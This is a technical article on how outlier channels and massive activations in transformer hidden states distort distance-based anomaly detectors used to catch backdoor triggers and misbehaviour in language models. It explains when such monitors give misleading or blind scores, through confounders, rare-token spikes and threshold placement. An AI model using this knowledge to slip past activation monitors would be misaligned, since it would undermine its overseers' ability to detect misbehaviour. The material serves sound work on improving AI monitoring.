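# How outlier dimensions and massive activations distort distance-based anomaly detectors in transformers

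## What distance-based detectors measure and what can distort them

A distance-based anomaly detector compares the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input with those it computed on trusted examples. It flags the input if the new numbers are far from those from the trusted examples. Researchers use this method to detect unfamiliar inputs, triggers that an attacker has planted in a model, and misbehaviour that developers did not foresee. The method is attractive because it needs no examples of the anomaly.

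These distances sum over all of a model's internal numbers. In transformers, the architecture of nearly all current large language models, a few of those numbers can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. The distance may then reflect a text's punctuation or length more than anything the detector was meant to find.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, and each coordinate of that vector is a channel (papers also write "dimension" or "feature dimension"). Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 4,096 channels (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*). A text of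 100 tokens therefore yields a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns at every layer. Some outliers span a whole column of that table, and others occupy a single cell.

Layers add to the hidden states instead of replacing them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for models of the Llama type as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

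Here $H_i$ holds the hidden states of all tokens, one per row, $d$ is the number of channels, and RMSNorm acts on each row $h$ separately. $F_i$ is either an attention block, which moves information between tokens, or a feed-forward block, which works on each token alone. Each layer has one of each. The running sum is called the residual stream.

Two consequences matter for a detector. A large value that an early block writes into the stream stays there until some later block writes its negative. And since RMSNorm rescales every row to length $\sqrt{d}$, a block receives only the direction of a hidden state, whereas a detector that taps the raw stream receives its length as well. (Length still counts for something inside the model: the longer the vector, the less a given addition turns it.)

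### From activations to an alarm

Building a detector starts with trusted data, which are examples assumed to be normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) fine-tuned two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names ("Alice-like") and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another ("Bob-like"). The trusted data were easy questions with Alice-like names, and the detector had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used safe conversations as trusted data. Min and colleagues used 200 clean examples.

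The builder runs the model on these texts and records a vector for each. Because a text has many tokens, the builder must choose how to get one vector from them. Min and colleagues use the last token, and record the change in its hidden state from one layer to the next instead of the hidden state itself. Another common choice is to average over all tokens, which *AP-OOD* (2026) criticises.

From the recorded vectors the builder then computes a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the $d \times d$ table of how the channels vary together. Write $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation of channel $j$. A new input with vector $x$ can receive any of four scores:

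$$D_{\text{Euclid}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j-\mu_j)^2}$$

$$D_{\text{cos}}(x) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot\mu}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}$$

$$D_{\text{diag}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\frac{x_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

$$D_{\text{Mahal}}(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Euclidean distance counts every channel in its raw units. The cosine score ignores length and compares directions only. Diagonal Mahalanobis distance divides each channel by its own standard deviation, so that a deviation of 3 in a quiet channel can outweigh one of 300 in a noisy channel. Full Mahalanobis distance also takes account of correlations. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write out its square as a sum,

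$$D_{\text{Mahal}}(x)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\left(u_i^{\top}(x-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where the $u_i$ are the uncorrelated directions along which the trusted data vary and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along each. The directions in which trusted data hardly move get the largest weights.

Averaged over the trusted data, channel $j$ contributes $\sigma_j^2$ to the squared Euclidean distance, so one channel with a huge variance can supply most of the total. Every channel contributes exactly 1 to the squared diagonal distance. The squared full distance averages $d$, provided there are enough examples to invert $\Sigma$. With 4,096 channels, a normal input should therefore have a full distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, which is consistent with the typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues report.

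The last step is to set the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm, usually by choosing an acceptable false alarm rate (the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake) and reading the threshold off the scores of normal examples. These should not be the examples used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, because a point lies artificially close to a mean it helped compute. Min and colleagues address this by refitting the last stage of their detector with one example left out at a time. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 10 percent and measured average rates between 12.5 and 15.7 percent on their four models. Lower target rates require more data, because with 200 examples a 1 percent threshold depends on the two highest scores.

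### Measuring success

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as one half. Saghir (2026) notes in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* that 0.5 is chance and that a value below 0.5 means normal inputs tend to score higher than anomalous ones. Saghir adds that squaring or otherwise stretching the score does not change AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Johnston and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distance on hidden states reached an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

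FPR95 is the share of anomalous inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of normal inputs, so lower is better. The name confuses people because "positive" here means a normal input. FPR95 is used mostly in work on images, including that of Janiak and colleagues.

In recall at a fixed false positive rate, "positive" means an anomaly. Feng and colleagues choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that a normal input exceeds it with probability $\alpha = 0.01$, and recall is then the probability that an anomalous input exceeds it:

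$$P_{\text{normal}}(S(x) > t_\alpha) = \alpha, \qquad R_\alpha = P_{\text{anomalous}}(S(x) > t_\alpha).$$

By this measure, a guard model (a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe) built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8 percent of misbehaviour across seven unforeseen kinds. Adding a Mahalanobis score raised that to 44.8 percent.

Outliers can make the three figures disagree sharply. Suppose 2 percent of normal inputs have extremely large distances, and every anomaly scores below those inputs but above the other 98 percent. AUROC is then 0.98 and FPR95 is a perfect 0, but recall at a 1 percent false positive rate is also 0, because the threshold falls among those 2 percent.

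### Anisotropy, outlier dimensions, massive activations and vector norm

Papers on extreme values in transformers describe several phenomena that overlap in practice, and a correction for one may do nothing for another.

Anisotropy is the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimate it as the average cosine similarity of $n$ random pairs of tokens,

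$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Anisotropy, as measured by $\hat{A}$, depends mainly on channel means. If a channel sits near 50 on every token, all hidden states point in roughly the same direction and $\hat{A}$ approaches 1, even if the channel is constant and so adds nothing to Euclidean distances. A channel with mean zero and enormous variance barely affects $\hat{A}$ but determines which tokens look alike. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses "anisotropic" in a different sense, for hidden states whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, which can happen even when every channel mean is zero.

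An outlier dimension is a channel (a column of the table) whose mean or variance across many tokens is far larger than that of most channels. Timkey and van Schijndel call such channels "rogue dimensions" and found that theirs had both a mean far from zero and a disproportionate variance. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) require that a channel be extreme on at least half of all inputs. A channel can meet one of these criteria and fail the other.

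Massive activations occur at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines one as a single value in a token's hidden state whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the hidden state's median. They appear in fixed channels, often at the first token of a text, and their values hardly vary between inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked two LLaMA2 models for overlap and found that none of the channels with massive activations was also an outlier dimension.

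That separation does not hold in every model. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found one channel of Qwen3-235B that is large on most tokens and enormous on the first. In GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next, they found channels that are large on all tokens but no massive activations. Anyone building a detector therefore has to check the particular model.

Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, often come up in the same papers. They are defined by attention weights, so distances between hidden states don't measure them directly. Sinks and massive activations tend to occur on the same tokens, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed the massive activations by changing the normalization, and the sinks remained.

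Finally, hidden states can vary in norm, or length. Doubling every channel of a hidden state doubles its norm without making any channel stand out, so norms can vary widely even in a model with no outlier dimensions. An outlier dimension can also make norms vary, as when a massive activation makes its token's vector very long. Janiak and colleagues, working with image models, warn that differences in norm can dominate the fitted covariance and make normal and anomalous scores overlap.

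### When a large distance means something else

A confounder for a distance-based detector is a source of large distances that is unrelated to the anomaly sought or hides it. Language can be a confounder. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili and ran them through their monitors, with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of ordinary safe text. The guard model alone flagged none of the translated conversations, but adding the Mahalanobis score raised the rate to 98.4 percent. The detector was working as designed, since the trusted data contained no Swahili, but someone looking for misbehaviour would learn nothing from the alarms. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the trusted data cut the rate to 7.6 percent.

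Subtler confounders can make a detector look better in testing than it is. On a collection of spam messages, Saghir tested a score based on how hidden states disperse and drift across layers. Its AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when he compared only spam and normal messages of similar length. Matching also changes which messages are compared, so length may not explain the whole drop. Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors on an earlier version of their task had only picked up the names, because every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob". When they varied the names, detection got worse or was no better on all but one dataset.

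A confounder can also move anomalies closer to the trusted mean. Saghir reduced each text to nine features of how its hidden states change between layers. On hate speech, a classifier trained with labels reached an AUROC of 0.644, while Mahalanobis distance on the same features and texts scored 0.444, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The hateful texts had a centre farther from the trusted mean but clustered more tightly around that centre. A group's mean squared distance from the trusted mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread, so a group with a farther centre can have a lower mean squared distance if its spread is small enough. The study is a single-author preprint whose main experiments use a very small model, though the arithmetic does not depend on the model.

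In none of these cases has the problem been traced to an outlier dimension. Outlier dimensions may still confound a detector, because the rogue dimensions described by Timkey and van Schijndel correlate strongly with punctuation and with a token's position in the text. A distance score that depends heavily on such dimensions will also reflect punctuation and position.

### A toy model

In an illustrative model that isn't meant to match any real network, hidden states have 4,096 independent channels. Values in 4,095 of them follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The last channel follows the same distribution except on one token in 128, where its value is 1,000. This token could be, for example, the first in each 128-token text.

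The spike is about 1,500 times the median magnitude of the other values, which meets the definition of a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured massive activations that peaked at 1,264 and 2,622 in two real models. The spike can also make the last channel look like an outlier dimension. The channel is unremarkable on 127 of the 128 tokens, but the spike raises its mean and variance over all tokens far above those of the other channels.

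In real models, several channels spike together, ordinary channels correlate, and some channels are large on every token. The toy model omits these features so that we can work out by hand how a single spike affects each score.

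## Finding the outlier channels and tokens in a model

The outlier's location is known in the toy model, but in a real model the builder has to search for it. The search needs only ordinary text, without labels or examples of the anomaly.

### A search procedure

1. Run the model on a sample of ordinary text and record the hidden states after every layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Format the text exactly as the detector will receive it, including any beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models expect at the start of the input. Use 32-bit precision where necessary: Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, needed it for Google's Gemma-3 models, whose largest values overflow a common 16-bit format.
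2. For each layer, compute every channel's mean, variance and kurtosis over all tokens. Also divide the channel's largest magnitude by the median magnitude of all values at that layer.
3. For each channel that ranks high on any of these measures, list the tokens and positions where its largest values occur.
4. Repeat on a second corpus of a different kind. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, compared general prose, scientific papers, mathematics problems, Python code and multilingual text. A channel that stands out on every corpus is probably a property of the model. One that stands out on a single corpus may reflect the text.

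Kurtosis measures how far a channel's variance comes from rare extreme values. For channel $j$ over $N$ tokens it is

$$K_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(\frac{h_{t,j}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^4,$$

where $h_{t,j}$ is the channel's value on token $t$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are its mean and standard deviation over the same tokens. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The spiking channel of the toy model has a mean of about 7.8, a standard deviation of about 88 and a kurtosis of about 126. A channel that sits near 50 on every token, with ordinary noise around that value, has a mean of 50 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis therefore points to a few cells in the table of hidden states, while a large mean or variance with low kurtosis points to a whole column.

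When one spike per text dominates a channel, longer texts raise the channel's kurtosis and lower its average magnitude. The kurtosis is close to the number of tokens per spike, so it would be roughly 4,100 for texts of 4,096 tokens. A value of 2,557 on the first token adds only 0.6 to the average magnitude over 4,096 tokens. Qiu and colleagues rank channels by average magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs. This works well for channels that are large everywhere, but it can place a channel with a rare spike far down the list, and it doesn't show the layer at which an outlier begins.

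Fixed thresholds can also miss outlier channels. The largest value that Qiu and colleagues found in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, far too small to count as a massive activation, yet channel 1572 of that model has consistently larger values than every other channel. The raw statistics are therefore worth keeping even when no channel passes a published test.

### What the search finds in different models

Sun, Chen and colleagues gave the first systematic account of massive activations in 2024. Others had noticed large values earlier, including Timkey and van Schijndel, who saw magnitudes of up to 3,000 near the end of GPT-2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found values 100,000 times larger than other activations, and some in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations in a hidden state are massive. They lie in channels 1415 and 2533,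 on the first token and on the first period or newline. In LLaMA2-13B they lie in channels 2100 and 4743, on the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on delimiters and on some words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, about 5.5% of the mean. An activation of median size had a standard deviation of 0.3. So a massive activation can be nearly constant relative to its mean and still vary hundreds of times more than an ordinary activation in raw units.

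To find out whether the model depends on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero at the layer where they first appear in LLaMA2-7B, and let the computation continue. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, went from 5.47 to infinity. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages did no harm either, which suggests that the model relies on their being large but not on how they vary. (A builder who deletes a channel from the detector's recorded vectors takes no such risk, because the model itself runs as before.)

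Owen and colleagues repeated the test on more models and found that the damage from zeroing varies widely. Perplexity rose from 5 to 26,000,000 in Mistral-7B and from 11 to 110 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4, and it did not change in OPT-6.7B. Replacing the values with their averages still did little harm. Zeroing tended to do more damage in models where the values rise abruptly, stay flat through the middle layers and fall abruptly at the end, but the researchers call this pattern weak and list exceptions.

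The location of massive activations varies across models. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models showed massive activations only when the input included a BOS token, so a builder who searches without the token but deploys with it would miss them. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, massive activations also appeared on content words such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models, the values kept growing through the layers instead of staying flat. One model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. In the models that had them, massive activations were few and stayed in a very small number of fixed channels.

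### How a massive activation arises

In LLaMA2-7B the large values first appear after layer 2, almost at full size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang et al., 2026) identifies one such layer in models of several sizes and families, and examines it closely in Qwen3-4B, where it is layer 7.

The process begins with attention. In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the vocabulary items of seven models in first position, and more than 98 percent developed massive activations there. The items rarely did so at later positions, so the word itself matters very little. Periods and newlines develop massive activations in a similar way, because several attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) in early layers make them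 attend mostly to themselves.

The next step is the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block, which also multiplies each channel by a learned weight that the formula in the previous section leaves out. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token has large values in the channels with large weights. It therefore enters the feed-forward block with a much larger norm than the other tokens.

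The feed-forward block does most of the amplification. In models of the Llama type it computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the three $W$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU returns roughly $z$ for large positive $z$ and roughly 0 for large negative $z$. The block thus multiplies two functions of the same input, and its output can grow with the square of that input.

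Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked this out for Llama 2 7B. There SiLU changes its input very little on the affected tokens, and the output in an outlier channel $k$ is approximately

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^{\top}h)^2.$$

The outlier channels share nearly the same direction $s$ and have unusually large $\lambda_k$. A token whose normalized hidden state points along $s$ therefore produces large activations in all of these channels at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Other tokens have almost no component along $s$, so they don't produce these activations.

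Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this. They checked the assumption about SiLU in six models and found that it roughly holds in only one. They attribute the effect to a single input channel, which is channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, that channel had a value of 8.8 on the first token and stayed between about −0.8 and 1.0 on the others. They then fed the block random vectors, and massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry into channel 894 but not when they moved it into channel 0 or channel 1742. They also proved that if one input channel has a large value $x$, the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. For channel 894, that vector comes almost entirely from one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and most of its magnitude lies in the channels that become massive.

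The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests, because both involve quadratic growth along a fixed direction. They differ on whether one channel is enough to define that direction and on how SiLU behaves. In the single-channel account, the trigger is in the normalized input to the feed-forward block, while the massive activation is in the residual stream, usually in a different channel. Someone whose detector uses the normalized input instead of the residual stream therefore has to repeat the search for outlier channels there.

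The residual stream then carries the values forward. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that later blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels, until a few blocks near the end cancel the large values. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Block 4 creates the massive activations and block 62 removes them, so a search of the final layer alone could miss them.

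### The link with attention sinks

The massive activations also explain why the same tokens often become attention sinks. Most current models normalize only the input to each block (pre-norm), so values in the running sum can grow without limit. When RMSNorm divides the hidden state of a token with massive activations by its huge norm, the ordinary channels shrink to almost nothing and only the outlier channels remain. All such tokens therefore enter the next attention block as nearly the same vector, and many attention heads learn to attend to that vector by default.

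Attention maps are a poor substitute for examining the hidden states, because attention sinks can survive without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured both in Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters that they trained themselves. An ordinary pre-norm model had a peak activation magnitude of 3,818, and 46 percent of its attention heads qualified as sinks under their measure. Adding a second RMSNorm at the output of each block cut the peak to 520 but left the sink share at 45 percent. In one run trained only on predictions with long preceding context, the peak rose to 38,470 while the share fell to 13 percent. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports a model with stronger first-token sinks but much smaller hidden-state norms than its baseline.

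### Why models develop them

Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that massive activations work as bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output whatever the input. Attention to the affected tokens adds nearly the same vector to every later token. To test this, they trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the model a separate place to store the constant. The model did not develop massive activations, and it predicted text as well as the standard version. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach a similar view and call massive activations implicit parameters.

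*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Many networks consist of units that respond linearly on either side of a boundary but differently on each side. If one channel has a very large value and the units give it enough weight, the input lies far from all their boundaries, so a small change cannot move it across any of them. This makes the network harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes.

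Their experiments support this. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, 59 percent of predictions survived an attack. Zeroing the four largest activations reduced that to 2 percent, while zeroing four random ones reduced it only to 57 percent. But zeroing the four largest also cut ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 percent, so some of the loss may come from general damage to the model. The researchers also saw large activations in a convolutional image network, where the activations grew gradually from layer to layer.

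The two explanations are compatible. A large constant can serve as a bias and also keep hidden states away from boundaries, and replacing it with its average would preserve both effects. OPT-6.7B and Phi-4 predict text almost as well without their massive activations, which is evidence against the bias explanation as a general rule. It is weaker evidence against the robustness explanation, because perplexity on ordinary text does not measure resistance to an attack. Neither explanation implies that a massive activation carries much information about what a particular text means.

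### Channels that are large on most tokens

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the early evidence for outlier dimensions to Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), who found them in smaller models, about the size of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, and to Puccetti and colleagues (2022), who linked them to how often tokens occur in the training data. If a channel follows token frequency, a detector may score a text as unusual just because it contains many rare words. The builder can check for this by comparing the token list from step 3 with token counts.

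Dettmers and colleagues (2022) proposed a rule for finding outlier channels in larger models, which Sun, Chen and colleagues applied to LLaMA2. A channel is an outlier if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25 percent of layers and on more than 6 percent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such channels and LLaMA2-13B had 25. None of them had massive activations, but Qiu and colleagues identify channel 1423 of Qwen3-235B as an outlier channel that also has massive activations.

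One explanation for channels that are large on most tokens, called residual sinks, is that the model uses them to control scale. A large value in one channel increases the norm that RMSNorm divides by, which shrinks all the other channels. The learned RMSNorm weights fit this explanation, because the weight for an outlier channel can be as small as 0.006 when the average is about 1. The next block therefore receives only a small fraction of the channel's raw value, whereas a Euclidean detector on the residual stream uses the full value.

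The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training, also affects outliers. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, Kaul and colleagues (2024) attributed the joint appearance of massive activations and attention sinks to optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues turned off weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, the peak magnitude rose from 3,818 to 12,275 and perplexity got slightly worse. Two models with the same architecture can therefore need different corrections.

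### Newer designs that shrink or move the outliers

Several recent architecture changes reduce outliers. The table compares the largest magnitudes in models trained with and without each change.

| Change | Peak without | Peak with | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gate on attention output, set by the current hidden state | 3,818 | 202 | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Gate on attention output | 6,000 | 2,800 | Qiu and colleagues |
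| The same gate plus a gate after RMSNorm | 6,000 | 430 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Linear attention in place of full attention | 6,000 | 510 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Dynamic Tanh in place of RMSNorm | 1,416 | 47 | Owen and colleagues |
| Extra learned key and value in each head | 1,416 | 1,512 | Owen and colleagues |

A gate multiplies a block's output by learned factors that depend on the input. This lets the model reduce an attention head's output directly, without sending the head's attention to a token that contributes little. Gating reduced the peak activation by 95 percent in one study and by about half in another, so a model described as gated may still have massive activations. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a gate on the value vectors alone reduces massive activations but leaves some of the attention sink in place.

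Dynamic Tanh squashes each channel separately, so a large value in one channel cannot rescale the others. It reduced the peak in all three studies that tried it, but Qiu and colleagues found that it made training unstable and the final model clearly worse.

The extra key and value removed massive activations from GPT-2 but failed to do so in a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters. The LLaMA result also shows a weakness in the usual definition. The largest value grew, but the median magnitude rose from 0.8 to 3.1, so the largest value fell from about 1,800 times the median to about 490 times. By the 1,000-fold criterion, the massive activations had gone. Owen and colleagues sensibly count the change as a failure. Qiu and colleagues attribute the absence of massive activations in GPT-OSS to a related mechanism, learned sink terms.

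Attention residuals give each block a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs instead of their plain sum, and the evidence on how they affect outliers conflicts. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a small pilot in which they cut the average peak from 97.9 to 38.9. Some of that drop is expected because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest input. But Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, warn that the design can amplify outliers.

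Outliers occur in different places in hybrid models, which replace most full-attention layers with linear attention. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Su and colleagues found that massive activations in these models peak just before each full-attention layer. In one family of models with 1.3 billion parameters, the values between peaks averaged 18 percent of the smaller neighbouring peak when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78 percent when one in three did. Neighbouring layers can therefore need quite different treatment in a hybrid with few full-attention layers.

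The token with the largest value also changes more often from layer to layer in hybrids, so a ranking by magnitude can mix up several tokens. Su and colleagues avoid this by choosing the token that receives the most attention and following it through all layers. They found the same pattern in 12 public models, including Qwen3.5, which already has gates on its full-attention layers. In the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, the peaks were in the same layers but differed in size. The builder should therefore measure the means and variances again after fine-tuning, even if the outliers have not moved.

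## How a few channels take over Euclidean and cosine scores

After finding an outlier channel, the builder can use each channel's mean and variance to work out how much of the detector's score comes from it, because both the Euclidean and the cosine score add up one term per channel.

### Each channel's share

Since channel $j$ contributes $\sigma_j^2$ to the average squared Euclidean distance from the trusted mean, its share of the total is

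$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sigma_k^2}.$$

The detector subtracts the channel's mean, so the mean doesn't affect the distance. If one channel has a standard deviation $r$ times that of every other channel, it contributes $r^2/(r^2+d-1)$ of the expected squared distance. That share reaches half when $r$ is about 64 in a model with 4,096 channels, or about 28 in a small model such as GPT-2, which has 768.

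Several moderate outlier channels can affect a distance score as much as one extreme channel. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) counts a channel as rogue when its root-mean-square value exceeds 15 times the layer's median, and finds that at most 1 percent of channels qualify in each model tested. If that size came entirely from variance, one channel at the threshold would contribute about 5 percent of the squared distance in a 4,096-channel model, and forty would contribute about 70 percent.

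Timkey and van Schijndel split cosine similarity in the same way:

$$\cos(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{x_j\,y_j}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

For two unrelated tokens, $x_j y_j$ averages $\mu_j^2$. If norms do not vary much, the average cosine similarity is therefore roughly

$$\hat{A}\approx\frac{\sum_j \mu_j^2}{\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2)}.$$

So $\hat{A}$ mainly reflects the channel means, but a detector depends on how scores differ between inputs. The product $x_j y_j$ has variance $\sigma_j^4+2\mu_j^2\sigma_j^2$, which is zero for a constant channel and largest for a channel with both a large mean and a large variance.

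A large constant channel still changes what cosine similarity measures. Suppose a channel always has the value $c$, and let $x'$ and $y'$ be the remaining channels of two hidden states. When $c$ is much larger than the norms of $x'$ and $y'$,

$$\cos(x,y)\approx 1-\frac{\lVert x'-y'\rVert^2}{2c^2}.$$

So cosine similarity ranks pairs by the Euclidean distance between their other channels, but its values lie in a narrow band near 1. With $c=640$ and 4,095 other channels of mean 0 and variance 1, nearly all similarities fall within 0.001 of 0.990. The order of the scores preserves the distance information if the builder computes them precisely enough. The usual 16-bit formats are too coarse for this because they store numbers just below 1 in steps of about 0.0005 or more.

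### The toy model worked through

The toy model's odd channel jumps to 1,000 on one token in 128. Its variance is about 7,752, while each of the other 4,095 channels has a variance of 1. The table gives scores for each kind of token, measured against the mean over all tokens.

| | Ordinary token | Rare token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 4,157 | 988,531 | 11,847 |
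| Share from the odd channel | 1.5% | 99.6% | 65% |
| Cosine score | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The odd channel contributes little to the Euclidean distance for ordinary tokens and almost all of it for the rare token, so the 65 percent average describes neither. The largest Euclidean distances just identify the rare token type.

If an anomaly shifts each of the 4,095 ordinary channels by half a standard deviation, the distance for an ordinary token rises from 64.5 to 72.0. Normal distances for such tokens have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the shift is obvious. But the rare token has a distance of 994 even on normal text. Rare tokens make up 0.8 percent of the data, so at a false alarm rate of 1 percent the threshold falls among the ordinary tokens and the detector still works. At 0.5 percent the threshold falls among the rare tokens, and the detector misses the anomaly on every ordinary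 token.

On the rare token itself, the same shift raises the distance from 994.2 to 994.8. This change of 0.6 would be detectable if the spike were exactly 1,000 each time, but the 5.5 percent variation that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in LLaMA2-7B would be 55 here, enough to hide it.

The cosine score fails differently because it weights each channel by its trusted mean, and in the toy model only the odd channel has a nonzero mean. The rare token points almost exactly along the mean and scores 0.002, the most normal score in the data. Ordinary tokens score close to 1, and the small differences between them come from noise in that one channel. The anomaly doesn't change that channel, so the cosine score can't detect it, and AUROC is about 0.5.

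Yet the toy model looks isotropic, with $\hat{A}$ at about 0.00006, because both tokens carry the spike in only one of every 16,384 random pairs. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) argues that outlier dimensions necessarily raise anisotropy because they shift all vectors in a consistent direction. That holds for channels whose mean is far from zero relative to their variance. A rare spike produces no such shift, so a low $\hat{A}$ does not rule out such a spike.

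### Measurements in four language models

Timkey and van Schijndel applied the cosine decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four models from 2018 and 2019 with 768 channels and 12 layers each. They ran 85,000 tokens from randomly chosen English Wikipedia articles through each model, 128 tokens at a time, then sampled 500,000 token pairs. They also analysed Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

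For every layer, they computed each channel's share of the average cosine similarity. They then removed the channels with the largest shares, recomputed the similarity of every pair, and took the squared correlation $r^2$ between the old and new values. An $r^2$ near 1 means that the similarities computed from the remaining channels account for nearly all the variation in the original ones.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest channel's share | $r^2$ without 1 channel | $r^2$ without 3 channels |
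|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

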